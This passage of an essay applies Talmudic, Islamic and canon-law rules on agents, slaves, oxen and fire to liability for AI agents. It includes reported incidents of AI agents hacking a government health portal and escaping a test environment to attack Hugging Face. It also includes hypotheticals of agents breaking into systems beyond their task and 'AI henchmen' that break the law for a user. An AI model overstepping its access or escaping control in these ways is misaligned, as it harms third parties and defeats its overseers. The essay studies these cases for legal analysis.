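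But it isn't clear that Rav Sama had trained refusals in mind. He was talking about an agent who does the errand only if he wants to. A courtyard with a locked gate keeps some animals out without choosing to. An AI agent does more than a gate, since it can consider what the password is for and whose it is. Even so, its refusal to write a computer virus doesn't show that it could have refused this request. A court would need evidence about this request, perhaps from running it again many times. If the AI agent complied every time, it would look more like the courtyard.

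Falk's explanation gives a defence to users who didn't expect the model to obey. A researcher who sends a model forbidden requests to check that it refuses them can truthfully say this, but a man who rewords his request ten times until the model complies can't.

### Islamic law: an appointment that is void

Muslim jurists also hold the person who does the wrong responsible. A contract of agency must have a lawful object, so an appointment to steal or kill is void. The baker's employee couldn't defend himself by saying he was the baker's wakil, because the appointment was void. A well-known hadith supports this view. A commander told his men to light a fire and walk into it, and they held back. Muhammad said afterwards that people owe obedience only in what is right.

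Under Article 89 of the Majalla, the person who does an act is responsible for it, not the person who ordered it, unless the person who gave the order used compulsion. Jurists disagree about how far compulsion shifts the blame. If a man commits murder because another man threatened to kill him unless he did, Abu Hanifa would execute only the man who made the threat, while the main Shafi'i view is that both deserve death.

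In a similar case in the Talmud, the lord of a town ordered a man to kill someone or die. Rava told him to let himself be killed, asking, "Why do you think that your blood is redder than his?"

Even when the agency is void, the sender may still be liable if the helper didn't understand that the act was wrong. Al-Khiraqi, a tenth-century Hanbali jurist, discussed a master who orders his slave to kill. If the slave knows that killing is forbidden, the slave faces execution and the master a lesser punishment. If the slave doesn't know, the master faces execution. Later Hanbalis explained that a slave who doesn't know is like an instrument in his master's hand.

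Al-Khiraqi's test depends on what the helper knows, unlike Ravina's and Rav Sama's. It is awkward to apply to current AI models because they can usually explain that theft is wrong, whereas he assumed that a slave who knew better could be punished. If nobody can punish the AI agent, applying his rule literally would leave nobody who could be punished as the thief. It seems more faithful to Islamic law to say that software has no legal capacity, so the baker stole the flour herself, using the agent as an instrument.

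The Hanafis also considered an agent whom the prohibition doesn't cover. Islamic law forbids Muslims to buy wine but lets Christians trade in it. If a Muslim appointed a Christian to buy wine for him, Abu Hanifa considered the purchase valid, though blameworthy. He reasoned that the Christian makes the contract in his own right, and that ownership then passes to the Muslim by operation of law, as with an inheritance. His two students rejected the purchase because they held that a Muslim can't appoint someone to do what he may not do himself. Even on Abu Hanifa's view, a Muslim couldn't validly buy wine through an AI agent, because the AI can't make a contract in its own right.

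### Canon law: the person who gives the order

In canon law, the agent's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the person who gave the order. Canon 2209 of the 1917 Code called the person who commands an offence its principal author. If the offence wouldn't have happened without him, he was, other things being equal, at least as responsible as the person who carried it out. Someone who only made the offence easier was less responsible. A person who fully withdrew his order in time was free of blame, even if the agent went ahead for reasons of his own.

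The rules on accomplices in canon 1329 of the current Code cover the person who commands an offence, though they don't mention him. People who plan an offence together can receive the same penalty as the principal offender, or another of the same or lesser severity. When an offence carries an automatic penalty, such as excommunication, an accomplice also incurs it if the offence wouldn't have happened without his help and the penalty is of a kind that can apply to him.

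If a priest tells his secretary to forge a baptism certificate, a Church court could punish both of them. If he has an AI agent forge it instead, he has no accomplice, because only a person can commit a canonical offence. By analogy with other tools, the priest himself is the forger.

Boniface VIII also dealt with agents who go further than the sender wanted. Under one of his decrees, a man who orders a beating can't be ordained if his agent kills or maims the victim, even if he expressly forbade the agent to do so. He was at fault in giving the order and should have realised what might happen. A user who tells an AI agent to break into a rival's account "but don't delete anything" is in much the same position if the agent deletes the records.

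### What an AI agent should do when told to break the law

Liability rules apply after the flour has been stolen, so it would be better if the AI agent refused to steal it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to be loyal to their principals only within the law and to refuse illegal orders. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for a principal when they expect to get away with it. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, because getting caught would be bad for its principal, but it might steal the flour for the baker if the mill kept poor records and was unlikely to notice.

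O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so a developer could train an AI agent to follow the law in general. Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would translate a few laws into code.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues' observation that agency law assumed that agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". The rabbis who spoke of the master and the pupil assumed the same, but software has no such obligation. Ravina dealt with the courtyard by holding its owner liable. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights.

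Under Ravina's test, if the prohibition on theft applied to the AI agent itself, the agent would be obligated and the baker would be exempt. The closest case is a slave who steals. The victim had to wait for payment until the slave was free. An AI agent may never have money, so its victim might never be paid. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem because they would keep the people behind an AI agent liable and offer their proposal as an addition to that liability. Any law that gives duties to software should probably state expressly that the user remains liable.

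O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A human official may refuse an illegal order, but an office staffed by AI henchmen would carry it out. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want proof that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before those agents receive government power.

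O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic tort law, and don't insist that AI agents obey every law perfectly. They would consider letting an AI agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. More than forty scholars discussed the research agenda at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

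A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, doubted that the project is worth the trouble, because an AI system that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. This is a fair point about an AI system that serves everyone's preferences. But the baker's AI agent serves the baker, who would prefer to have the flour, so following her preferences might lead it to break the law to get it.

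*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the more serious difficulty that an AI agent could obey every existing law and still do damage, because some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. If the baker orders an AI agent to steal, a court could look at her intent instead, but this doesn't help when the agent chooses an illegal method that she never thought of.

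Human law can also be unjust. The master in the Talmud is God, but an AI agent would follow laws made by legislatures, and a government can sometimes legalise what it wants to do. The lord who threatened Rava's questioner may have been the highest authority in town. A law-following AI agent would help against an official who breaks the law, but much less against one who can change it, unless a constitution prevents the change.

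When the law is clear, as it is with the password, the AI agent should refuse, tell the baker why, and perhaps offer to look for cheap flour elsewhere. It shouldn't pretend to have tried and failed, since she might then give the job to someone else without learning that it was illegal. When the law is unclear, the agent should usually explain its doubt and ask her how to proceed. A delivery that might break a parking rule calls for less caution than a payment from someone else's account.

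An AI agent can refuse to do wrong only if it knows what it is being asked to do. The baker could say that the account is hers, or divide the job so that one AI agent tests the password, another places the order and a third arranges delivery. Each agent might see nothing wrong, like the watchman who led out the stolen ox. On the Tosafot's reasoning, the baker would be liable because she, unlike the agents, knew that the credit belonged to her rival.

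## Who pays when an agent causes harm unasked

The baker was at fault when she told her AI agent to steal flour. Suppose instead she only asks it to find out why her order is late. The AI agent gets into the mill's control system, moves her order to the front of the queue, and accidentally turns on a sprayer that ruins $10,000 worth of wheat. She would have stopped it if she had known. If nobody owes the miller anything, he bears the whole loss.

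### The ox

*From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* (Nevins, 2019) begins with a distinction in Jewish law between damage people do with their own bodies and damage their property does. The baker did nothing to the wheat herself, so the natural place to start is the rules on property, the best known of which concern an ox.

If an ox gores another animal for the first time, its owner pays half the damage. After witnesses have testified to three gorings and the owner has been warned, the ox is "forewarned" and the owner pays in full. Half damages come out of the value of the ox, so the owner never owes more than the ox is worth, but full damages have no such limit. An ox may be forewarned for only one kind of victim, according to a Mishnah quoted in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence Versus Free Will*. If it has a record of goring people but not animals, its owner pays in full for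 a person and half for a cow.

The half rate applies because goring is unusual for an ox. Eating and trampling are ordinary, so the owner pays in full for the damage they cause on the victim's land, even the first time. The owner pays nothing if the damage happens in a public place. Under Maimonides' more general rule, an animal that does what its species always does counts as forewarned from the start.

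If an AI agent is like an ox, a court would need to know what is normal for AI agents. It would also have to decide whether the mill's control system is more like the miller's field or a public road. The field seems the better comparison, since the agent had to get past a lock.

Nevins also notes that the Talmud treats the half rate as a fine, and someone who admits to an act that carries a fine doesn't have to pay it. The owner of a self-driving car who reported an accident might therefore owe nothing. This would encourage companies to disclose what their AI agents had done, but the victims would go uncompensated.

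### Fire

Someone who lights a fire that spreads to a neighbour's field must pay for what it burns (Exodus 22:5). He pays in full, even for a first fire, if he didn't guard it against ordinary wind, but is exempt if an unusually strong wind carried it past precautions that would normally have been enough.

Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* considers which kind of property an AI agent resembles. It sits on a computer, like a pit in the ground, but it may travel between computers like fire, and it makes choices like an animal. The essay cites Rabbi Shaul Moshe Alter, who suggests that someone who releases a computer virus is liable either because the virus does its harm elsewhere, like fire, or because it is a kind of movable pit.

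The choice matters because each category has its own exclusions. The owner of a pit pays for injuries to people and animals but not for damaged equipment, so if AI were classed as a pit, its owner wouldn't pay for a car it crashed. Someone who lights a fire pays for things in the open but not for things that are covered. Jewish Vues points out that this could exclude financial records, which are among the things an AI agent is most likely to damage. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to the miller's wheat, since anyone would expect to find wheat in a mill.

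Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a teaching sheet, has students argue that AI is a pit, an ox or a fire, and ranks fire as the least predictable of the three. But the person who lights a fire usually pays in full, because he knew when he lit it that fire spreads. So an owner can't avoid paying merely because his property is hard to predict.

### The slave

The Mishnah (Yadayim 4:7) records a dispute between the Pharisees, whose views the rabbis followed, and their rivals, the Sadducees, over whether a master must pay for damage his slave causes. The Sadducees argued that a man pays for damage by his ox, although he has no duty to make the ox keep the commandments, so he should also pay for damage by his slaves, toward whom he does have that duty. The Pharisees replied that a slave has understanding and an ox does not. If masters were liable, a slave whose master angered him could burn someone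 else's grain and leave the master to pay for it.

In Maimonides' version (Theft 1:9), which the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics reproduces, slaves are their master's property, but he can't guard them because they have minds. An angry slave might burn a heap of grain worth a thousand dinars. As with theft, the slave himself has to pay once he is free.

Jewish Vues suggests that an AI agent might resemble a slave because both can choose what damage to do. If you tell an agent to move money between your accounts, it might decide to move money out of other people's accounts as well. A master is exempt from paying for damage his slave does, and whether you would be exempt too depends on the reason. Meir Auerbach, a nineteenth-century authority, thought biblical law made the master liable, but the rabbis exempted him so that slaves wouldn't do damage out of spite. That exemption presumably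 wouldn't extend to software, so you would pay. Avraham Karelitz, a leading twentieth-century rabbi known as the Hazon Ish, thought the Bible never made the master liable, in which case you would owe nothing for damage done by a slave-like AI agent.

### The wheat under each model

Treating the AI agent as the baker's property, the models give these results:

| Model | What the baker owes for $10,000 of wheat |
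|---|---|
| Ox, unusual behaviour, no record | $5,000, but no more than the AI agent is worth, and nothing if she admits it first |
| Ox, forewarned | $10,000 |
| Ox, ordinary behaviour in the miller's domain | $10,000 |
| Fire, poorly guarded | $10,000 |
| Fire, well guarded but carried by a freak wind | Nothing |
| Slave, on Karelitz's view | Nothing |
| Slave, on Meir Auerbach's view | $10,000, if the exemption doesn't cover software |

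The first row may be worse for the miller than it looks. Half damages are capped at the value of the animal that did the damage, which made sense when an ox was worth enough to cover much of it. But the baker probably rents her AI agent. If all she owns is the rest of a $20 subscription, the miller might get at most $20.

The slave model is worse still for him, since an AI agent will never go free and earn the money to pay him.

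### Self-driving cars

The Israeli rabbis Sprung and Malka compared a self-driving car to a donkey as part of a longer argument about damages. According to Nevins, they began with Karelitz's view that people who set a car or motorised plough in motion are liable for what it does, even after they take their hands off the controls. They thought a self-driving car was different because it acts by itself, in ways the user couldn't have anticipated.

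They gave several reasons for largely exempting the user:

- Someone who sets a dog on an enemy has done something forbidden, but the law doesn't treat the bite as directly his, because the dog directs itself.
- If a man ties someone up in the path of water and releases it, he is a murderer. If he causes a flood that reaches the victim later, the flood is a "second force", and the death isn't entirely his doing. A car that sets off at the user's request and later hits something may be a second force too.
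- Two people who collide while running in a park both had permission to run there and knew the risk. Drivers will likewise come to accept the risk of self-driving cars.
- Jewish law makes people pay for some indirect damage, but ordinarily only if it was direct enough, immediate and certain to follow. An accident on a car journey isn't certain.

They concluded that users shouldn't pay for freak accidents or failures they couldn't have foreseen.

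Nevins calls their treatment of damages excellent but limited. They don't settle whether the machine makes decisions as an extension of its owner or as an independent actor, or whether an AI system can be forewarned like an ox. They also leave out violations that do no damage, such as work on the Sabbath, and the design of the car, including whose life it should protect in a crash.

The question about forewarning seems the most damaging of these, because a failure that nobody could have foreseen in the first car is easy to foresee in the hundredth. The argument from the park also works much better for roads than for the mill. The miller was keeping wheat in his own building, behind a password, and had accepted no risk from the baker's software.

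Other rabbis divide the responsibility differently. In Jewish Action's *The Next Frontier in Jewish Law*, Rabbi Yosef Zvi Rimon compares a self-driving car to a bull that gores, so the owner is the first person who might have to pay. The owner could blame the programmer, but one could reply that the owner should have made sure the programmer's work was good enough. Rimon thinks the result depends on why owners have to pay for damage their property causes. If they pay because the property is theirs, the car's owner has to show that the accident was beyond his control. If they pay because they were careless, someone has to show that he was careless.

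Rabbi David Ohayon, in Meshiv's *Autonomous vehicle with automatic driving*, uses the industry's levels of automation to decide when the owner pays for damage. At level 3 a person must supervise the car, so an owner who doesn't must pay, like someone who leaves a fire unguarded. At levels 4 and 5 the car needs no supervision, and he exempts the owner. He adds that some authorities would still make the owner pay if civil law does, because anyone who puts a car on the road accepts the rules of the road.

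Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster* answers the argument about indirect damage. Under the usual exemption for such damage, *gerama*, ChatGPT's owner would owe nothing if the chatbot revealed the recipe for Coca-Cola. But courts enforce payment for a related category, *garmi*. On a medieval view that Moses Isserles adopted, *garmi* is indirect damage that happens often, and the payment is a penalty. The Israeli rabbi Asher Weiss applied this to bounced cheques, reasoning that most damage in a modern economy is indirect and that a legal system couldn't govern such an economy if it ignored that damage. The essay extends his reasoning to AI, so owners would pay for damage that is typical and foreseeable.

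This test seems to fit AI agents better than Sprung and Malka's narrower one. It also gets stricter over time, because each kind of accident becomes more foreseeable once it has happened to a few people.

### Islamic law: trust, fault and the direct actor

In Islamic law, a wakil holds his principal's property on trust. Under Article 1463 of the Majalla, he owes nothing if it is lost without his fault or negligence. The three grounds jurists usually give for making him pay are transgression, negligence and breach of the principal's terms. Suppose the baker gives a man $200 to carry to the mill. If robbers take it from a locked box, she bears the loss. He has to repay her if he left the money on a market stall, or if he lost it travelling at night after she told him to go by day.

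By analogy, a company that holds a user's money or passwords for an AI agent might be a trustee. Jurists generally accept a trustee's word, on oath, that he wasn't careless, so the person who lost the property has to prove that he was. A user could hardly prove that if the company has all the records.

In the early Islamic period, dyers and tailors could claim that a customer's cloth had disappeared through no fault of their own. The caliph Ali reportedly made craftsmen pay for missing goods, reasoning that nothing else would keep people honest. Many jurists adopted this rule, though they disagreed about how far it extended. The rule is a good precedent for making the company that runs an AI agent show what happened when the agent causes harm.

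Trust liability protects the principal. The miller is a third party, and his claim depends mainly on whether someone did the damage directly or only caused it indirectly. Under the Majalla, someone who does damage directly pays even if he meant no harm (Article 92), while someone who causes it indirectly pays only if he acted wilfully (Article 93). If both are involved, the direct actor is responsible (Article 90). In the standard example, one man digs a pit in the road and another pushes an animal into it, and the man who pushed the animal pays.

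If the AI agent is merely a tool, the baker is the direct actor and owes the miller $10,000, even if she was innocent. If the agent is an actor in its own right, she is at most an indirect cause and owes nothing. The agent can't owe anything either, because it has no dhimma.

Hanafi jurists disagreed about an intermediate case, in which a man opens a birdcage and the bird flies away. Abu Hanifa held that the man owed nothing, because the bird chose to fly. Al-Shaybani held him liable, because a bird's choice has no legal weight and anyone knows that a bird will fly out of an open cage. Al-Shaybani's answer fits the wheat case better, because an AI agent's choice can't relieve someone else of a debt that the agent itself can't owe.

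Islamic law is more lenient than Jewish law toward the owners of animals. In a well-known hadith, Muhammad says that nobody owes compensation for an injury by a beast, and Article 94 of the Majalla repeats the rule for animals that act of their own accord. But under Article 929 the owner pays if he watches his animal eat someone's crops and does nothing, or if neighbours have told him to tie up a goring bull and he hasn't. In another hadith, about a camel that got into a garden, Muhammad ruled that gardeners must guard their gardens by day and herders must guard their animals by night. Most schools other than the Hanafi follow this rule. It puts the duty on whoever can reasonably be expected to be watching, which for an AI agent working overnight is probably the company that runs it.

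These rules rest on a verse of the Qur'an, "No bearer of burdens bears another's burden" (6:164). The verse is a strong reason not to make the baker pay for someone else's wrong, but it presupposes a second person with a burden of his own, and there is no such person in this case.

### What a master risked

In Islamic law, the closest case to an independent agent with limited funds is the slave authorised to trade. His master had limited liability for his debts. In Hanafi law, creditors could take the slave's stock and, unless the master paid, have a court sell the slave himself, but they couldn't take the master's other property, such as his house. Shafi'i jurists limited creditors further, to the trading assets and whatever the slave could pay after he was free.

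An AI agent with a $500 account and no access to the user's other money would be a rough modern equivalent. This limit works for contracts because a shop that deals with the agent can find out about the $500 and refuse to extend more credit. But the miller never agreed to deal with the baker's AI agent and couldn't have asked how much money it had, so there is no reason to limit his compensation to $500.

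### Sharing the loss

Proposals for spreading losses from AI draw on two other Islamic institutions. The first is *kafala*, or guarantee, in which one person becomes liable for another's debt alongside him, and the creditor may claim from either. If the AI agent's developer guaranteed the baker's debts for damage the agent caused, the miller could claim directly from the developer.

But a guarantee has to back a debt, and the AI agent itself owes nothing, so the law first has to make the baker or some company liable. The developer would also have to guarantee a debt that doesn't exist yet, because the miller's loss hasn't happened. Hanafi jurists allow guarantees of future debts, while the main Shafi'i view rejects them. Most jurists also forbid charging a fee for a guarantee, which removes the obvious commercial reason to give one.

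The second institution is *takaful*, or mutual insurance. Members donate to a common fund, the fund pays those who suffer a covered loss, and a manager runs it for a fee, often as the members' wakil. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted cooperative insurance in 1985 as an alternative to commercial insurance. If 1,000 bakers each put in $30 a year, the fund could pay for three ruined loads of wheat annually.

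*Takaful* resembles an older rule under which a man's kin shared the compensation when he killed someone by accident. Jurists reconciled this rule with the verse about burdens by treating the payment as mutual help, so the relatives pay but take on no guilt. The same reasoning applies to bakers who have done nothing wrong.

The fund works less well if all 1,000 AI agents run on the same model. Careless people make mistakes at different times and places, but a flaw in the model could soak the wheat at 200 mills on the same morning. That would cost $2 million, and the fund has $30,000. The developer would have to contribute, or the fund would need reinsurance. A developer that pays nothing also has less reason to fix the flaw.

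### Canon law: fault, mandate and benefit

Canon 128 requires anyone who unlawfully harms another, by a juridic act or by any other act done with malice or negligence, to repair the damage. For an accident like the one at the mill, compensation is therefore owed only if somebody was careless. By analogy, the miller would have to show that the baker gave her AI agent access it shouldn't have had, or ignored an earlier warning. Canon law has no equivalent of the rule for the ox, whose owner may have to pay half the damage without proof that he was at fault.

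Two other canons divide the cost between an institution and the people who act for it. Canon 639 covers members of religious orders. If a nun buys a van for the convent on her superior's mandate, the institute is liable for the price. If she buys it without any permission, she is liable instead of the institute. But the seller may always bring a claim against whoever profited from the contract, which can include a convent that uses the unauthorised van.

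Under canon 1281 §3, which covers administrators of Church property, a parish answers for an administrator's invalid act only to the extent that it benefited. Suppose a priest has a roof replaced for $10,000 without the written permission required for the act to be valid. If the new roof is worth $6,000 to the parish, the parish should owe at most $6,000. If the act was valid but unlawful, perhaps because the priest skipped a consultation that wasn't a condition of validity, the parish answers for all of it and can then recover its loss from him.

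The last rule is a sensible model for companies that deploy AI agents. The institution pays the outsider who dealt with it, then seeks to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A company can't recover money from software, so it would have to claim against the supplier. But all of this concerns contracts. For the ruined wheat, canon law offers little beyond canon 128 and, in practice, recourse to the civil courts.

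### User, deployer or developer

So far the baker has stood for everyone behind the AI agent. But a bakery-supply firm (the deployer) may have offered her the agent, and another company (the developer) may have trained the model. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that neither the deployer nor the developer can fully anticipate what such a system will do, and asks whether they should still be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

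In the Talmud, when several people contribute to a fire, the last one to make the situation dangerous pays for the damage. If one man brings the fire and another then brings the wood, the one who brought the wood is liable. If the wood came first, the one who brought the fire is liable. If a third man fans the fire, he is liable. But if only the wind fans it, everyone is exempt. Nevins worried that so many people might contribute to a self-driving car accident that the law would similarly exempt them all, although he thought somebody had to be responsible.

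The rules on borrowed animals are more helpful. Someone who borrows or hires an ox takes over the owner's duty to guard it. If he thought the ox was harmless and it turns out to be forewarned, he and the owner each pay half the damage. The rabbis asked why the borrower should pay anything, since he could say that he had borrowed an ox and not a lion. They answered that he must have known it was inclined to gore. Under that rule, the baker and the developer would owe the miller $5,000 each if the baker knew that AI agents sometimes break into things and the developer knew that this one had done so repeatedly. If the baker knew nothing, she has a good case for paying nothing, and the developer should pay it all.

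Two incidents show why the developer's knowledge matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a health research task at the time. The breach became public in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls to prosecute the company. There were also delays in Canberra, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

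In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI first learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without their usual safeguards in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

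California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

OpenAI built the models and was running the tests, so in the Hugging Face case there is no separate user to blame. The remaining question is whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. If the allegations are true, its models had escaped many times before, like an ox that has gored repeatedly. OpenAI might answer that an ox counts as forewarned only once its owner has been warned, and that it didn't know about some of the earlier escapes. The California Attorney General says that it ignored or missed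 the signs. A rule that counts only the warnings an owner has noticed would reward owners for not looking, so the fire model seems better for a company that runs dangerous tests. Under that model, OpenAI had to guard against an escape whether or not one had happened before.

Under Maimonides' rule, an owner is fully liable, from the first time, for harm an animal causes by behaving in a way that is normal for its species. OpenAI's reply that every lab has the problem would therefore also weaken its defence.

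California has also barred one defence by statute. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The bill added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

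The ban still lets a defendant present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and the miller must still prove his claim. In Talmudic terms, the baker can compare her AI agent to a fire spread by an unusual wind, but not to a slave with a mind of its own. The suit against OpenAI relies instead on unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, but its objection to the word "rogue" rests on much the same idea.

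### Why independence lowers the bill

Under several of these rules, the owner owes less as the agent becomes more independent. In Ohayon's scheme, the owner may have to pay at level 3 but not at level 5. A man who sets a dog on someone is less liable than one who strikes the blow himself, and a master pays for damage done by his ox but not by his slave. Rav Sama's test followed the same pattern for wrongs that a principal had ordered.

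This is quite reasonable for a single owner, because the baker can't supervise a decision that she doesn't know about and couldn't have prevented. But an AI company chooses how independent to make its product. If the company owed less for harm each time it made the product more independent, it could save money by removing the user's controls, and the person whose wheat was ruined would be worse off with each such change.

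The reasons behind the slave rule don't support such a result. A master couldn't guard a slave because the slave had a will of his own and could walk out at night. A company can limit what an AI agent has access to, record what it does and switch it off. These controls sometimes fail, as the Hugging Face attack shows, but the company can still decide not to run the agent at all. The fear of spite is also less relevant to AI agents, because although one might do great damage, there is little reason to think it would do so to bankrupt an owner who had insulted it.

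Full liability for every unexpected harm might stop some companies from offering useful AI agents. But insurance can turn an occasional $10,000 loss into a small regular cost, and a product whose price can't cover the damage it does may not be worth having. The fire rule also makes an exception for truly freak winds.

The paradox mostly disappears if the duty passes to someone else instead of shrinking. When the baker supervises the AI agent, she should pay for harm caused by supervising it badly. When nobody supervises it, whoever decided that it could safely work alone should be responsible. Ohayon is probably right that the owner of a level 5 car shouldn't pay for harm its driving causes, but his answer leaves out the manufacturer.

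### Objections to the slave analogy

Some readers will find any comparison between software and slaves offensive. In discussing the Talmudic sources, Nevins says it is offensive that they accept slavery and class women with slaves. He still uses the sources because he is asking how agency works when the people involved have unequal standing.

The analogy between AI agents and slaves faces at least two moral objections. First, slaves were people who suffered from being treated as property, and it is ugly to use the law that did this to them as a template for shopping software. Second, if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, rules borrowed from slavery would be among the worst places to start, because they were designed to benefit from a mind while ignoring what that mind wanted.

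Despite both objections, historians and lawyers still have good reason to study the old cases. The cases contain much of what these traditions worked out about agents who can think but can't own anything, and leaving them out would make the law look kinder than it was. But a modern legislature doesn't need to build on them. The exemption for masters depended on the slave having a human mind, so a company that claimed it would have to argue that its product is like a person when damages are owed and like property otherwise. A company with fixed capital can also provide the limited fund that made the trading slave useful, and a law could require the company to carry enough insurance to pay the miller.

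## Ending an agent's authority, and agents left running

While the baker's AI agent is comparing flour prices, a customer cancels an order for two hundred loaves. The baker no longer needs the flour, so she messages the agent to stop, but it orders 100 kg from the wholesaler a minute before it reads her message. If the agent's authority ended when she sent the message, the wholesaler has no sale, but if it ended only when the agent read the message, she has bought the flour.

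### Jewish law: a husband who changes his mind

The Mishnah (Gittin 4:1) discusses a husband who sends his wife a bill of divorce and then regrets it. In the text that Hadran publishes, he can cancel the bill by telling the agent, by sending a second agent after the first, or by getting word to his wife before the bill arrives. Once she holds it, he can no longer cancel it, even if he had been chasing the agent from the start.

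Whether a statement cancels a bill of divorce depends on its wording. "It is void" and "I do not want it" both cancel the bill. "It is invalid" and "It is not a bill of divorce" have no effect, because they only describe the document, and describe it wrongly. Similarly, "It shall be pottery" cancels the bill, but "It is pottery" does not.

"Do not give it" is less clear. According to Yeshiva.co, the Rashba, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, thought these words at least suspended the agent's task. Another view is that the agent may deliver the bill only while the husband still wants the divorce, and a third is that he may continue until he hears something close to a formal cancellation. The Rashba's approach seems best for software. A user who types "that's not the desk I meant" hasn't clearly cancelled anything, but it does little harm for an AI agent to pause and ask.

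The rabbis also asked whether a husband who had cancelled a divorce sent through an agent could later use the same bill of divorce. Rav Nahman said he could, because words can undo an agent's appointment but not a physical document, and the law follows him. By analogy, telling an AI agent to stop might leave a signed payment mandate or a saved card usable, so a careful user would revoke those too.

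At one time, a husband could also cancel the bill before a court in another town, without the agent or the wife hearing of it. Rabban Gamliel the Elder, a first-century leader, forbade this for the sake of *tikkun olam*, "the betterment of the world". In the Talmud, as My Jewish Learning's *Gittin 32* explains, the phrase generally means an adjustment to the law that helps society run well. Without the ban, the agent might deliver a void bill, and the wife might remarry while still legally married to her first husband. Rabbi Yohanan worried about the children of the second marriage, whom Jewish law would bar from marrying most other Jews. Reish Lakish worried about wives who did hear of the cancellation and so could not remarry.

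If a husband ignored the ordinance and cancelled in secret, Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi held that the cancellation still worked, while Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel held that it didn't, since otherwise the court's authority would mean nothing. On his view, though, the rabbis would be freeing a woman who was still married under biblical law. The Talmud answers that every man marries subject to the rabbis' consent, so they can annul the marriage itself.

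### Death and loss of sanity

A husband's death ends the authority of every agent in the chain because they all draw their power from him, as Mar bar Rav Ashi says in the passage in the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics. Dafyomi.co.il gives the more practical reason that when the principal dies, his marriage ends or his property passes to his heirs, so the agent has nothing left to act on. An agent who left an old or sick husband at home may still deliver the bill of divorce on the presumption that the husband is alive (Gittin 3:3). If the husband was already dead, the bill has no effect.

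Insanity is a harder case. A husband may be sane when he appoints an agent to divorce his wife but insane by the time the agent carries out the divorce. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Gittin* treats the question as which of these two moments determines validity. Maimonides looked to the appointment, so he considered the divorce valid under biblical law. In his view, the rabbis invalidated it only so that people wouldn't think an insane man could divorce his wife. The *Tur*, a fourteenth-century code by Jacob ben Asher, treats the divorce as invalid under biblical law. Maimonides' view fits Engel's account of a transferred power, and the *Tur*'s fits the extended-arm account.

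Karo's code has a similar rule for a husband who orders a bill of divorce while he is well and then falls mentally ill. Nobody may write the bill until he recovers (Sefaria, *Shulchan Arukh, Even HaEzer 121*). Isserles adds that it may then be written and delivered even if he objected during his illness, since an objection made in that state has no more legal force than an order.

If a woman with dementia has an AI agent that pays her heating bill, on the *Tur*'s reasoning the agent would lose its authority just when she began to need it. Many secular legal systems allow "durable" powers of attorney, which continue after the principal loses capacity, and Maimonides' view is closer to this approach. But the woman can no longer notice the agent's mistakes or dismiss it, so someone else should have the power to check its work and dismiss it.

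### Islamic law: whether the agent has to know

A principal may dismiss his agent (wakil) whenever he likes, unless another person's rights depend on the appointment. For example, under Article 1521 of the Majalla, a debtor who pledges property and appoints an agent to sell it if he defaults can't dismiss that agent without the creditor's consent.

In Hanafi law, an agent keeps his authority until he learns of his dismissal, and what he does before then is valid (Article 1523). Al-Marghinani argues that a secret dismissal would harm the agent, who could owe a seller for goods his principal no longer had to take.

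The main Shafi'i view is that dismissal takes effect at once, whether or not the agent knows. On this view, a principal can dismiss an agent without his agreement, and so without his knowledge too. The prevailing Hanbali view is the same. Maliki jurists disagreed, and the philosopher Ibn Rushd (Averroes) recorded one Maliki opinion under which the authority ends for each person when that person finds out, so a merchant who hadn't heard of the dismissal could still rely on the agent.

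The Majalla protects some third parties in a similar way. If a creditor appoints a debt collector in front of the debtor and later dismisses him, the dismissal doesn't affect the debtor until he knows of it (Article 1525). A debtor who pays the former collector in good faith owes nothing more.

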